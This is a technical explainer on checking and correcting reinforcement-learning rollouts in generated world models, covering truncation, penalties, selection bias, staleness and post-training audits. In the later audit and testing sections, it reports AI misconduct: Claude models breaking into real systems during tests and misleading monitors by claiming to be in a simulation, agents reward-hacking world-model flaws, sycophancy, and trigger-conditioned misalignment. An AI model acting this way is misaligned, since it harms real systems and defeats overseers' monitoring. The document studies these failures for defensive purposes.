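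A false ending also changes the returns computed for earlier actions. In a single update, the change is multiplied by γλ for each step back. If λ were 0.95, a drop of 49.85 would lower the return one second earlier (20 steps) by about 17 and the return ten seconds earlier by almost nothing. Later updates would carry the effect further back as the value head learned the lower value.

Cutting with an estimate is safer, but the developer has to choose which state to estimate from. Suppose the world model makes a diamond appear from nowhere and the check flags it. The value head may give the flagged state a high value, so an estimate from that state would still reward the agent for reaching it. Estimating from the last clean state avoids this.

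Dreamer 4 sets the return at a rollout's last state equal to the value estimate, so the difference between them is zero. Its policy update counts zero as positive, so the published formula, taken literally, makes the last action slightly more likely, even if that action led to the flag. A developer can prevent this by leaving the last state out of the policy update.

### Masking, replacing and penalizing

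Masking keeps the rollout whole but leaves the flagged steps out of the loss, so the policy does not learn which actions to take in those states. The return still includes the rewards from those steps, so if one of them earns a reward for an impossible event, the actions before it still get credit. Dreamer 4's world model also uses the last 192 frames as context, so the flagged frames still influence the unmasked frames that follow.

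Masking can also change how much the other steps count. Dreamer 4 averages its policy loss separately over actions that did better than expected and actions that did worse, then gives both averages equal weight. If 400 actions in a batch did worse than expected and the mask removes 200 of them, each of the remaining 200 counts twice as much.

To replace the flagged part, the developer regenerates from the last clean state with new random noise. This works well if the flagged event was a world model error, such as a cup turning into a bowl. If the event was a realistic result of the agent's action, regenerating until the result is clean hides the risk. Letting the policy choose a new action doesn't solve this, because the rejected action never receives a bad return.

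A penalty keeps the rollout going but lowers the reward at the flagged step. Unlike ending the rollout, this lowers the target whether the agent expects gains or losses. The table gives the target for the state before the flag, with a penalty of 5.

| Response | If the agent expects gains | If the agent expects losses |
|---|---|---|
| Cut and estimate | 50 | −50 |
| True ending | 0.15 | −0.15 |
| Penalty, then continue | 45 | −55 |
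| Penalty, then true ending | −4.85 | −5.15 |

Ending the rollout with a penalty fixes the reversal only if the penalty is large enough. In the bottom row, the agent that expects losses still does better by reaching the flag, because it gets −5.15 instead of −50. The penalty would have to exceed 49.85 to discourage the agent from reaching the flag.

Penalties also make the classifier's mistakes part of the reward. False alarms always lower the reward, so they are a systematic error, which Timor and colleagues found that more rollouts cannot average out. Suppose a classifier wrongly flags 1% of harmless frames in daylight and 5% in the dark, and each flag subtracts 5 points. The agent loses an average of 0.05 points per step in daylight and 0.25 in the dark, so it learns to avoid caves even if they contain nothing unwanted.

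### How dropping rollouts can make risky actions look safe

Dropping a flagged rollout removes all of it from training, including its outcome. If rollouts with bad outcomes are flagged more often, the remaining rollouts make outcomes look better than they are.

Suppose an agent in a game like Minecraft can reach diamonds by digging straight down or by cutting a staircase. Digging straight down earns 10 in 60% of attempts, but in the other 40% the agent falls into lava and earns nothing, so the average return is 6. The staircase always earns 8, so it is the better choice. If a screen flags the agent burning in lava as violent imagery and the developer drops those rollouts, digging straight down appears to earn 10 every time. The agent learns to prefer digging straight down, even though it still falls into lava in 40% of attempts in the real game.

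The size of this selection bias is

E[R | kept] − E[R] = Cov(R, K) / P(K = 1)

where R is the return, K is 1 for a rollout the developer keeps and 0 for one the developer drops, and Cov is the covariance, which is positive if the kept rollouts tend to have higher returns. For digging straight down, the covariance is 2.4 and the developer keeps 60% of the rollouts, so the bias is 2.4 / 0.6, or 4 points.

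A more accurate screen can make the problem worse. If the screen catches half of the lava deaths, digging straight down appears to earn 6 / 0.8, or 7.5, and the staircase still looks better. Once it catches more than 62.5% of them, digging straight down looks better, though a developer who judged the screen by recall alone would consider this an improvement.

Dropping rollouts does little harm if the flagged content is unrelated to how well the agent did. For example, the world model might occasionally generate an offensive poster on a wall, whichever way the agent turns. Then the covariance is about zero, and the main drawback is the extra computation. Dropping 20% of rollouts means generating 25% more to keep the same number.

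Dropping a rollout can also leave gaps in the situations the agent practises. Hafner and colleagues start only one rollout from each stretch of recorded play, to keep the data varied. If the developer drops that rollout without replacing it, the agent gets no practice from that starting point in that batch. The agent would most often lose starting points near hazards, where it probably needs more practice.

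Hafner and colleagues guarded against a similar bias by keeping the selected successful sequences out of the world model's prediction training. This is only indirect evidence about dropped rollouts, because dropping them changes how the policy values its actions, not how the world model predicts.

The developer can often remove the unwanted frames without removing the outcome. In the lava example, the developer could stop each flagged rollout at the last clean frame and record a true ending with a return of zero. Digging straight down would again average 6, and the agent would learn about the danger without training on the burning. This works because death ends the attempt. If the agent would have survived, the developer would need to estimate the value of what came next.

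### Methods built for unreliable predictions

Researchers have studied early stopping and penalties mainly as ways to handle a world model's errors. Their methods typically use an ensemble, a group of models trained separately on the same recordings. The models' predictions tend to be similar for situations common in the recordings and to differ for unfamiliar ones.

Janner, Fu and colleagues (2019), in *When to Trust Your Model*, introduced MBPO, which limits errors by keeping rollouts short. The agent collects experience in the real environment, and the model starts many rollouts from states in that experience, each lasting k steps. The algorithm still estimates the value beyond the last step, so it does not treat the cut as an ending. A lower limit on the real return, J, shows the trade-off:

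J(π) ≥ J_branch(π) − 2r_max · [γᵏ⁺¹ε_π / (1 − γ)² + γᵏε_π / (1 − γ) + kε_m / (1 − γ)]

J_branch is the return calculated with the short rollouts, and r_max is the largest possible reward. ε_π measures how far the policy has moved from the one that collected the data, and ε_m is the model's error under the current policy. Longer rollouts shrink the first two terms but increase the last. An earlier version of the limit was so pessimistic that it was best at k = 0, which means not using the model. Janner and colleagues justified using the model by measuring how well it predicted the results of new policies.

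On a simulated four-legged robot, MBPO performed as well after 300,000 real steps as a leading method without a world model did after 3 million. On a simulated hopping robot, increasing the rollout length k from 1 to 15 steps during training worked best, but single-step rollouts gave much of the benefit. Rollouts of 200 steps did worse, and rollouts of 500 steps were too inaccurate to learn from.

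MBPO can correct its model with new real experience. Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, adapted it to fixed recordings by subtracting a penalty wherever the model is unsure:

r̃(s, a) = r(s, a) − w · u(s, a)

Here u is the estimated model error for action a in state s, and w sets the size of the penalty. If u is never smaller than the true error and w is large enough, a policy's return in the real environment is at least as high as its penalized return in the model. Yu, Thomas and colleagues used the largest spread that any model in the ensemble predicted as u, which isn't guaranteed to be at least as large as the true error.

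MOPO averaged about 37 on 12 sets of recordings from D4RL, a public benchmark on which a random policy scores about 0 and an expert about 100. MBPO, which lacks MOPO's penalty, averaged about 24, and MOPO did better on 11 of the 12 sets. In another test, a simulated cheetah had to learn to jump from recordings of it running. MOPO's return was 4,017, compared with 2,971 for MBPO and 1,809 for the best recorded attempt, so the penalty did not confine the policy to copying the recordings.

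Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues (2020), in *MOReL*, used a hard stop instead. If any two models in the ensemble disagree by more than a threshold, the agent moves to an absorbing state called HALT, which it can never leave:

next state = HALT, with reward −κ at every later step

Under Dreamer 4's discount, HALT would be worth −κ / (1 − 0.997), or about −333κ. A large enough κ solves the reversal problem. For the agent that loses 0.15 per step, κ = 0.15 makes HALT worth −50, the same as continuing, and any larger κ makes HALT worse. The halt state in *Manifold-Constrained Energy-Based Transition Models for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) has a reward of zero, so it would still attract an agent that expects losses.

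MOReL achieved the best result in 12 of 20 test settings. Without the halt state, the same kind of agent often learned a good policy at first, but its performance could fall quickly after a few hundred updates. Kidambi and colleagues also reported an average D4RL score of 64 for MOReL and 37 for MOPO. That gap is weak evidence that hard stops work better than penalties, because Ni and colleagues list a much higher average of 70.3 for MOPO in a later comparison on the same kinds of tasks. *Revisiting Design Choices in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2021) reports that the code released for MOReL does not include the halt state and uses a different penalty from the one in the paper.

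A soft penalty, unlike a hard stop, lets the policy pass briefly through an uncertain area and return to a familiar one, but the penalty's weight needs careful tuning. Li and colleagues tested several weights on a simulated ANYmal D, a four-legged robot, using five prediction heads to measure uncertainty. With a weight of 0.5 or below, the policy earned high rewards in the world model but failed outside it, often colliding with things or being unable to walk. At 2.0 or above, the robot mostly stood still. A weight of 1.0 worked, but other tasks may need a different one.

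### When early cuts do harm

Ni and colleagues removed the penalty and relied on cutting with an estimate. Their method, NEUBAY, uses an ensemble of 100 models and stops a rollout when the models' disagreement exceeds a threshold. They set the threshold from the models' disagreement on the recordings. A setting of 1.0 puts it at the highest level found there, and a setting of 0.9 puts it at the level that a tenth of the recorded situations exceed.

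| Threshold | Average D4RL score over 12 sets |
|---|---|
| 1.0 | 80.1 |
| 0.999 | 69.6 |
| 0.99 | 45.1 |
| 0.9 | 22.5 |

The early cuts hurt because they made the agent rely too heavily on its own value estimates, which rose far above what the policy earned. When a rollout is cut after H steps, the estimate has weight γᴴ in the target. At Dreamer 4's discount, this weight is 97% after 10 steps and 21% after 512. Although one cut with an accurate estimate changes nothing, cutting thousands of rollouts early with estimates that are too high can ruin the policy.

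This matters for content screens with many false alarms. If a screen wrongly flags 1% of frames and its errors are independent, it will cut harmless rollouts after an average of 100 frames, when the estimate still has a weight of 74%. Dreamer 4 may be less vulnerable than NEUBAY because it keeps the policy close to recorded human behaviour. Even so, a developer should track both how many rollouts the screen flags and how long rollouts last after screening.

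MBPO's success with short rollouts is consistent with this result because it keeps collecting real experience, which can correct estimates that are too high, whereas NEUBAY learns only from fixed recordings. Ni and colleagues also found that a small penalty made little difference to the average D4RL score, while the largest penalty they tried lowered it from 80.1 to 57.4.

Two other recent papers refine the decision to stop a rollout. *On Rollouts in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proposes limiting both the uncertainty at a single step and the total over a rollout, which helps when many small errors add up. *Adaptive Rollout Truncation Based on Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) uses a similar cut while training the world model, before any policy learns from it. On ANYmal D, this reached about the same accuracy with roughly 72% less rollout computation.

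### Confident predictions of unwanted content

These methods penalize or stop a rollout based on how uncertain the model's predictions are, so they can miss unwanted content that the model predicts with low uncertainty. If the training recordings include many street fights, the models in an ensemble may predict a punch almost identically. MOPO would then subtract almost nothing from the reward, and MOReL and NEUBAY would let the rollout continue. An empty greenhouse that appears nowhere in the recordings could trigger all three, although it contains nothing unwanted.

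Uncertainty estimates can also miss physically impossible predictions. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, describes ensemble disagreement as a measure of what a model does not know because its data is limited. But models trained on the same one-sided data can agree on a wrong prediction, such as a successful lift when a robot's grip is too weak. Wang and colleagues list MOPO as a defence against errors in a model's predictions, but they warn that predictive accuracy alone does not establish safety.

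Ensembles are also harder to use with large video models. The robots in these experiments have states of roughly a few dozen numbers, so training even 100 models is practical. Running five copies of Dreamer 4's dynamics model would take about five times the computation. Li and colleagues' design, in which five small heads share one larger network, would need less computation, but its heads may also share more errors.

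A developer who wants to catch both model errors and unwanted content needs an uncertainty measure and a content classifier, and should respond to them differently. When uncertainty is high, the model's next frames may be wrong, so it makes sense to cut the rollout before them and estimate the remaining value. When the model realistically predicts that a robot will knock a knife onto someone, the developer can remove the frames that show the injury but should keep the penalty for it in the return.

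## Checking finished rollouts before the agent learns from them

A developer who trains in rounds, rather than on one fixed dataset, can let the rollouts finish and check them before each policy update. The developer stores each batch until a checker has read every rollout in full, then updates the policy using only the rollouts that pass.

Storage is rarely an obstacle. Dreamer 4 represents each frame with 8,192 numbers. At two bytes per number, a rollout of 1,200 frames takes about 20 megabytes, and 1,000 rollouts take about 20 gigabytes.

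### What hindsight adds

A live check can use only what has happened so far, while a check on a finished rollout can also use what happened afterwards. Suppose a robot's gripper closes around a cup and the reward head scores a successful grasp, but two seconds later the gripper rises and the cup is still on the table. A live check would probably have accepted the score, but a check on the finished rollout can catch the mistake before the agent learns from it. Later frames can also show that a rollout is harmless. For example, a character lying motionless on the floor may look like a victim of violence until it gets up and continues exercising.

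Holding a batch also lets the developer compare rollouts. One rollout in which the agent stands facing a wall means little, but 300 such rollouts in a batch of 1,000 suggest that the agent has found a fault in the world model that earns it reward. Such counts can still miss a problem. In Kieto's experiment, reward and deaths inside the world model did not track the policy's collapse in the real game.

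Coverage is 100% because the checker examines every rollout before the update, but recall is usually lower. If 20 of 1,000 rollouts are unwanted and the checker catches 90% of those 20, about two are still used to update the policy.

Those two are probably of a kind the checker often misses. Suppose the 20 unwanted rollouts use two shortcuts equally often, and the checker catches 99% of one and 81% of the other. On average, 0.1 rollouts with the first shortcut get through and 1.9 with the second. If both shortcuts earn high rewards, the policy trains far more on the second, and as that shortcut makes up more of the unwanted rollouts, the checker's recall falls from 90% toward 81%. Rejecting rollouts can therefore steer training toward shortcuts the checker misses, though less directly than a penalty does.

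The developer must generate the whole rollout before checking it, which takes Dreamer 4's world model about 57 seconds on one H100. This wastes little time when unwanted content is rare. If the checker rejects 2% of rollouts of equal length, stopping them early could have saved at most 2% of the generation time. If it rejects half of them, it is probably worth adding a check that runs during generation and uses little compute.

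### How SIMA 2 learns from scored rollouts

In Google DeepMind's SIMA 2, a model also reviews finished rollouts before training, but it does so to score how well the agent did its task. *SIMA 2* (SIMA Team, 2025) describes an agent built on Gemini Flash-Lite, a small version of Google's Gemini model. The agent takes in video frames and an instruction and responds with keyboard and mouse actions. The team trained it first on human play and then by reinforcement learning on tasks whose outcome a program could verify. For new worlds without such programs, the team used other Gemini models to set tasks and judge the results.

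The task setter runs alongside the agent and can change the task during an episode. The team prompts it to give instructions that the agent can probably carry out from the current state. It can also receive evaluation results and set more tasks of the kinds the agent does badly.

After an attempt, a Gemini reward model rates the video from 0 to 100, and a score of 50 or more counts as success. The criteria in its rubric include whether the agent completed the task and whether it avoided unnecessary actions. The team calibrated the rubric on a small set of rollouts so that the scores agreed with people's preferences between pairs of rollouts. The reward model needs only the video and the written goal, so it can score attempts in Genie's worlds, where no game program tracks objects or progress.

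Google DeepMind then adds the scored rollouts to a bank of experience and uses it to train later generations of SIMA 2, according to *SIMA 2* (2025), the company's announcement of the agent.

The team first tried this in ASKA, a Viking survival game that it had left out of the earlier training. The original agent succeeded at fewer than a quarter of a fixed set of tasks. After several rounds of training on its own experience, it scored above 50 on all of them, and its average score passed that of people with hours of practice. In a second test, the task setter chose the tasks. The resulting agent got much further through the game than the original and built a shelter within an hour.

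For the Genie 3 experiment, the team trained the agent in urban worlds and tested it in natural ones. Most tasks involved finding the way to an object, such as a lollipop in a candy store or, in the test worlds, a red mushroom. Scores rose on nearly all the training tasks, often by 25 points or more. The new agent also beat the original on a majority of tasks in the natural worlds, where it had not trained. The team calls this a preliminary example of an agent learning inside a general world model.

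The size of the gains is less certain than their direction. The reward model used in training also graded the results of the fixed-task test in ASKA, and the Genie 3 scores appear to come from the same model, so some of the improvement could be behaviour that the rubric scores too highly. The shelter test is better evidence because people gave the agent its instructions and the game determined what it could build.

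All these scores measure task performance, and the paper reports no screen for unwanted content at this step. An agent that knocked over a shopper on its way to the lollipop could still score well on both criteria the paper names, because it would have completed the task without a detour.

A content check would be fairly easy to add, because a model already reviews each video before training. The developer could use the same model for the content check, but should keep the result separate from the score. If violence took 30 points off a rollout that would otherwise score 90, the remaining 60 would still count as a success. A different model would be safer for the content check, since one model may misread the same scene twice.

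Laboratories also monitor training for other reasons. According to OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026), the company does so as one way to measure alignment, or how well a model's behaviour matches what its developers intend.

### How old a held batch becomes

The policy may change while the checker works. Suppose the policy updates once a minute and checking a batch takes ten minutes. If training stops until each check finishes, it is idle for ten of every eleven minutes. If training continues on batches that have already passed, each new batch is ten updates old by the time the policy learns from it.

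Training that continues in this way is a form of asynchronous reinforcement learning. Developers of language models use it because some answers take much longer to generate than others. *FlashREINFORCE* (2026) distinguishes two measures of how stale a rollout is. Policy lag is the number of updates since the policy version that generated it. Policy drift is how far the current policy's probabilities have moved from that version's.

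Li, Ling and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?*, split the lag into two parts:

lag = (average of c − vₜ over all steps) + (j − c)

Here vₜ is the version of the policy that generated step t, c is the version in use when the rollout finished, and j is the version about to learn from it. Suppose version 100 generates the first half of a rollout, version 101 generates the second half, and version 111 learns from it. The lag is 0.5 + 10, or 10.5 updates. Checking adds only to the second term, j − c, which grows by one with each policy update while the rollout waits.

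The developer can often shorten the wait by checking each rollout as soon as it finishes instead of in batches. At the speeds that Cao and colleagues measured for their video model, one chip takes about 95 seconds to decode and check a 1,200-frame rollout, so a group of 160 chips would need about ten minutes for 1,000 rollouts. If 1,000 new rollouts arrive every minute, the developer needs ten of these groups, or 1,600 chips, to keep up. If the rollouts finish at a steady rate, the same 1,600 chips could start on each one when it is ready and finish checking it about 95 seconds later. That cuts the lag from ten updates to about two.

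Human review is much harder to fit into this schedule. A reviewer watching at normal speed needs a minute for each one-minute rollout, so checking 1,000 rollouts a minute would occupy 1,000 reviewers. A developer would probably send reviewers only the rollouts that the automated check flags as doubtful.

### The importance ratio

A stale batch over-represents actions that the old policy preferred. Training can correct for this by multiplying each action's contribution to the update by its importance ratio:

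ρₜ = π_now(aₜ | hₜ) / μ(aₜ | hₜ)

In *FlashREINFORCE*, aₜ is a token and hₜ is the text before it. For an agent in a generated world, aₜ would be an action and hₜ would be what the agent had observed up to then. The numerator is the action's probability under the current policy, and μ is its probability under the old policy, which chose it.

Suppose the old policy turned left at a junction 80% of the time and right 20%, while the current policy turns left 60% of the time and right 40%. A held batch with 100 visits to the junction contains about 80 left turns and 20 right turns. Each left turn gets a weight of 0.6 / 0.8, or 0.75, and each right turn gets 0.4 / 0.2, or 2. After weighting, the batch counts as about 60 left turns and 40 right turns, which matches the current policy's proportions.

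The correction makes the data less informative, because the 40 weighted right turns come from only 20 real ones. A common measure of this loss is the effective sample size, which is the square of the summed weights divided by the sum of the squared weights. Here it is 100² / 125, or 80, so the 100 old visits are about as informative as 80 fresh ones. Li and colleagues describe VCPO, a method that adapts the size of each update to the effective sample size.

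The developer has to save μ when the agent acts. *FlashREINFORCE* warns that recomputing it later may give a different value, because the software that generates rollouts and the software that trains the policy may compute slightly different probabilities.

A ratio for each action also corrects only part of the mismatch, because it adjusts for how often the agent turns right at the junction but not for how often it now reaches the junction. Correcting both requires multiplying the ratios along the rollout, which can give a single long rollout an enormous weight. Weighting can't help with a cave that the old policy never entered, because the rollouts contain no data from it.

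The ratio corrects only for changes in the policy. It would not correct for changes in the world model if the developer retrained it while a batch was waiting. Dreamer 4's world model stays frozen during imagination training, so old rollouts remain valid samples of what it generates, and the developer can recompute their value estimates from the stored latent states.

Large ratios can make training unstable, so many algorithms limit them. The widely used PPO stops an action from pushing the policy further in the same direction once its ratio leaves a fixed range, often 0.8 to 1.2. With that range, a right turn that worked out well would contribute nothing, because its ratio is already 2.

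*Stale but Stable* (2026) argues that a single range works poorly for asynchronous training. A narrow range slows learning from the many tokens whose probabilities have hardly changed, while a wide one allows updates as large for the stalest tokens as for reliable ones. The paper proposes tightening the range only for very stale tokens, and only on the side where an update would move the policy further from the one that generated them.

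### How much staleness training tolerates

Recent measurements come from language models. *DORA* (2026), which presents a system for asynchronous training, reports almost no loss when the lag stays within three updates. Answers from the current policy passed 58.9% of the time, compared with 55.6% for answers one update old, but the gap vanished when the comparison used problems of equal difficulty. Long answers tend to come from harder problems, and they are more often stale because they are more likely to finish after an update. The stale answers had a median length of 1,495 tokens, against 1,015 for the current ones.

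*DORA* also puts an upper limit on the loss in answer quality. The policy was improving by 0.113% per update, so answers three updates old should be at most 0.34% worse. The same arithmetic gives about 1.1% for ten updates. However, this doesn't measure how much a policy learns from old answers, since good answers can still be a poor guide to what the current policy should change.

Li and colleagues measured learning directly by training Qwen3-8B, a language model from Alibaba, on mathematics problems and admitting only answers that were at most k updates old. Larger values of k slowed early learning, most clearly at k = 8. Scores on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition showed a similar trend. In the ten-minute example, every rollout would be ten updates old, whereas k = 8 only sets a maximum age, so the slowdown could well be worse. *Stale but Stable* adds that growing staleness can threaten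 stability later in training.

The two results are compatible if a lag of a few updates does little harm and a lag of eight or more does noticeable harm. Neither gives a limit that a developer can simply copy for an agent in a generated world, because one update may change some policies much more than others. Drift is a better guide than lag, and Li and colleagues estimate it from the start of each answer:

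drift = average of |log π_now(aₜ | hₜ) − log μ(aₜ | hₜ)|

If every action has become 1% more likely, the drift is about 0.01, whether that took one update or ten. The developer could measure the drift of a held rollout by running the current policy over its stored states, then train on batches with little drift and replace the others.

Waiting for the slowest rollouts also uses chip time. PACE, a method from Li and colleagues, avoids that wait and discards finished answers when too many have piled up. If the pool holds N answers and the target is N*, the basic rejection rate is (N − N*) / N, so for a pool of 400 and a target of 300 it is a quarter. Across six mathematics benchmarks, PACE raised average accuracy by 18.7% over unfiltered asynchronous training, which accepts every finished answer, in the same time. It matched training that waits for every answer while using 47.1% less chip time.

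PACE gives full weight to the time an answer spent waiting, but less weight to lag from the generation stage if the drift was small. If it simply discarded the oldest answers, the model would practise mainly on easy problems, because the oldest answers are often long answers to hard ones.

An age limit on held rollouts could bias training much as dropping flagged rollouts does. Suppose the checker clears most rollouts in a minute and sends the doubtful ones to a slower model that takes ten. A limit of five updates would discard every doubtful rollout, including those the slower model would have accepted. If many of them show an agent working near knives or fire, the agent loses practice where it needs it. The developer could give doubtful rollouts a longer limit and rely on the importance ratio, or generate new rollouts from the same starting points.

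SIMA 2's schedule allows much more time for slow checks. Its scored experience stays in the bank until a later generation of the agent trains on it, so a ten-minute content check would add little to the delay, and even an overnight one might be acceptable. The improvement in ASKA and Genie 3 suggests that an agent can learn from experience collected this way, though the SIMA Team did not compare it with training on fresh rollouts.

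## What can be checked and repaired after training

By the end of training, any rollout that passed the earlier checks may have shaped the policy. The developer can still read the stored rollouts to see what the agent was trained on, and test the finished agent to see how it behaves. These checks can give different results, because an agent may learn nothing from an unwanted rollout or learn a bad habit from rollouts that look harmless.

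### What to store during training

Nautiyal (2026), in *Which Rollout Taught It That?*, studied how reinforcement learning taught a language model an unusual habit. The training logs held only hashes of the model's answers, which are short codes computed from the text that can't be turned back into it, so Nautiyal had to generate new answers from a saved version of the model and study those instead.

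The most direct record of an agent's training in a generated world is the latent states or the video, together with the actions, the task and the rewards. Dreamer 4's latent states would take 20 megabytes per 1,200-frame rollout, or about 20 terabytes for a million rollouts. The actions for a million rollouts would take only about 5 gigabytes, because each of the roughly one billion possible combinations of keys and mouse movement fits into four bytes.

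A developer who keeps only the actions has to run the world model again to see what happened. This reproduces the world only if all the other inputs match: the prompt or opening frames, any live prompts and their timing, the model version and settings, and the random seed, the number from which the software derives its noise. The developer does not need the old policy, because its actions are already logged.

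Even then, a replay can drift from the original. Chips can round the same calculation slightly differently after a change of hardware, software or batch size. A world model builds each frame on earlier ones, so a tiny difference can grow into a different scene. The developer can confirm that a replay is exact by checking that hashes of the old and new latent states match. If exact replay is not possible, or if another company hosts the model and may replace it, the developer should store the latent states (with the decoder) or the video.

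Replay also takes chip time. At 57 seconds per rollout, replaying 1% of a million Dreamer 4 rollouts would take about 159 hours on one H100.

### Auditing a random sample

Suppose a run contains k unwanted rollouts and an audit examines a randomly chosen fraction f of all the rollouts. The chance that the audit includes at least one unwanted rollout is about

1 − (1 − f)ᵏ

If a run contains 100 unwanted rollouts, an audit of a random 1% of its rollouts has a 63% chance of including at least one of them. On average, it includes one and leaves 99 unread. The policy may have learned from all 100, so an audit can show that a problem exists without removing it.

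If 100 rollouts are unwanted, a random 1% audit has a 63% chance of including at least one, and a 3% audit has a 95% chance. If only ten are unwanted, a 1% audit has less than a 10% chance of including one. Reviewers may also miss unwanted rollouts that they read. If they recognize only 60% of them, the chance that a 1% audit catches any of the 100 falls from 63% to 45%.

An audit that finds no unwanted rollouts gives only a rough upper limit on how many the run contained. If the audit covers 1% of the rollouts, the developer can be 95% confident that there were fewer than about 300. The sample has to come from the whole run, because a shortcut learned in the last tenth of training won't appear in rollouts from the first nine tenths.

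### Searching all the records

Random audits are a poor way to find very rare events. In 2026, Anthropic investigated cases in which its Claude models broke into real computer systems during cybersecurity tests that should have had no internet connection. An AI-run search of about 141,000 transcripts found three incidents. It missed a set of transcripts from tests that also had internet access, which contained a fourth incident. Anthropic noticed this set only later, while gathering records for the outside evaluator METR.

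Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, including some from reinforcement learning. It first filtered for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million transcripts (about 2%) that matched. This search found the same four incidents and no others as serious. The four incidents comprised seven runs, so a random audit of 1% of the transcripts would have had a 7% chance of including any of them.

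Web addresses are easy to search for, but unwanted events in generated video may have no equally searchable marker. An index of image embeddings, like the one NVIDIA keeps for its source clips, could be the first stage of a search for events that look distinctive. It would be less useful for finding faulty rewards, which may look the same as correct ones.

Reviewers should also be careful with an agent's own account of what it did. Anthropic found that its new offline monitors, which read a model's written reasoning, would have missed the most serious incident because the model had repeatedly written that it was in a simulation.

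Stored records can also expose faults in the training process. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* reports that OpenAI built an automatic scan, ran it on earlier training runs, and found that some models grading rollouts had been able to read the trained model's private reasoning. This could teach a model to write reasoning that earns a better grade. Anthropic had made the same mistake in 8% of the reinforcement-learning episodes for three of its models. A check of the rollouts' content alone could easily have missed this, because the fault lay in what the graders received.

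### Testing the finished agent

A behavioural test puts the agent in chosen situations and records what it does. It needs no training logs, and it can reveal habits the agent learned from rollouts that no screen flagged. For example, Kieto's tests in the real game showed a collapse that measurements inside the world model had not detected.

The test should not run only in the world model that trained the agent, because an agent that has learned to exploit a flaw in that model will do well in any test that contains the same flaw. Wang and colleagues note that the value of testing in a world model depends on how independent the model is of the system under test and on whether it covers the conditions the agent will meet.

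Detecting rare failures requires many trials. If an agent completes 1,000 test episodes without a failure, its failure rate could still be as high as 0.3%, at 95% confidence. That figure applies only to situations like those in the test.

Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) showed in *Conditional misalignment* how much a standard test can miss. They fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on a mixture of ordinary helpful answers and code with undisclosed security flaws. Earlier research had found that training on flawed code alone can make a model give malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. With the mixture, the rate of such answers on standard questions stayed below 0.4% for GPT-4o and 2.1% for GPT-4.1, even when 90% of the examples were flawed code.

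Dubiński and colleagues then told the models to format their answers as Python strings, which made the test resemble the training code. With flawed code making up only 20% of the training mixture, the rates were now 22.3% for GPT-4o and 31.2% for GPT-4.1. In another experiment, 20% of the training examples were fish recipes with a poisonous ingredient. GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 8.7% of the time when a user mentioned being bored on a fishing trip, and never when the user mentioned being bored on a road trip.

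These models learned from fixed examples, and the effect may be weaker when a model learns from its own output, as in imagination training. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 to give wrong answers to trivia questions under an instruction that asked for them. They then tested it on other questions with the same instruction. It gave misaligned answers 11.6% of the time if it had trained on its own responses, compared with 21.6% if it had trained on another model's. But a similar change did not help Qwen3-32B, so training a model on its own output is not a reliable safeguard.

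Commercial developers have had similar trouble. In 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o too eager to agree with users. Its offline tests "generally looked good", and the small number of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers had felt the behaviour was slightly off, according to a passage from OpenAI quoted by the software blogger Willison (2025). Anthropic's audits before release also did not reveal how badly its models would behave in the four incidents. The company had never tested them on a cybersecurity exercise that gave mixed signs of being real and had no solution within its permitted scope.

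Anthropic could build such a test once it knew what to look for. In a simulated version of the worst incident, Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time. Agent developers can likewise build tests from stored rollouts. If an audit finds that an agent shoved people aside in generated crowds, the developer should start some tests from the crowded scenes in the flagged rollouts, because tests in empty corridors would reveal little about this behavior.

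### Returning to an earlier checkpoint

If a checkpoint (a copy of the model saved during training) predates the problem, the simplest repair is to go back to it. OpenAI did this with GPT-4o. According to the passage Willison quotes, the company changed the model's standing instructions on a Sunday night to limit the harm, then began fully restoring the previous version on Monday. Restoring an old checkpoint does not prevent the next run from going wrong in the same way, so OpenAI also announced in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that it was changing its training techniques.

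For an agent, the developer has to restore the policy and the value head together, along with the world model and reward head if they changed during the run. Choosing the right checkpoint can be hard. Suppose a run contains 100 unwanted rollouts and a random audit finds one of them, at update 6,400 of 10,000. That one is equally likely to be any of the 100, so on average about 50 came earlier. The developer would have to search the earlier records before trusting the checkpoint from update 6,000. Restoring a checkpoint also loses everything useful the agent learned after it.

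A developer who restores an agent's earlier checkpoint should also remove the flagged rollouts from any bank of experience like SIMA 2's, because training on them again could bring the problem back. OpenAI described a loop of this kind in its language models, which had developed a habit of mentioning goblins. Training had rewarded playful language under a personality setting called Nerdy, and some of the rewarded answers mentioned goblins. The habit then appeared in more rollouts, and later fine-tuning on model-generated rollouts reinforced it, even outside the Nerdy setting.

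### Why removing one rollout does not undo its influence

Suppose an agent walks through a wall in one rollout because of a fault in the world model, and collects a large reward. The update makes this action more likely, so 20 of the next 1,000 rollouts include it, and 60 of the 1,000 after that. If the developer deletes the original rollout and trains again on the rest of the log, the agent still learns to walk through walls from the other 80. The policy might have produced few of those 80 if it had never trained on the original.

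*RL-IF* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) separates two ways a rollout influences later training. It changes the policy's parameters, which later updates build on, and it changes which rollouts the policy produces next. A rollout's effects can reverse over time. In a simulated moon landing, some samples that looked harmful within one round of training proved helpful over several.

Rege (2026) proves in *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* that deleting an experience from a fixed log can give the wrong sign for that experience's effect. In a two-round example, a learner tries the worse of two options and gets a poor result, which steers it toward the better option. Reducing the weight of this experience therefore makes the final policy worse if the learner collects the second round again. If the second round is held fixed, the same change seems to improve the final policy.

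Logs can be enough in principle if the learner affects later experience only through its actions, as it does with a frozen world model. Rege's correction reweights the later log with importance ratios, like those for stale rollouts, but these ratios compare the policies that training would have produced without and with the experience in question. The correction multiplies the ratios over every later action in the run, not just those in one rollout. If a million actions each become 0.01% more likely, the product is about 2.7 × 10⁴³, so after a long run the developer usually has to generate new rollouts instead.

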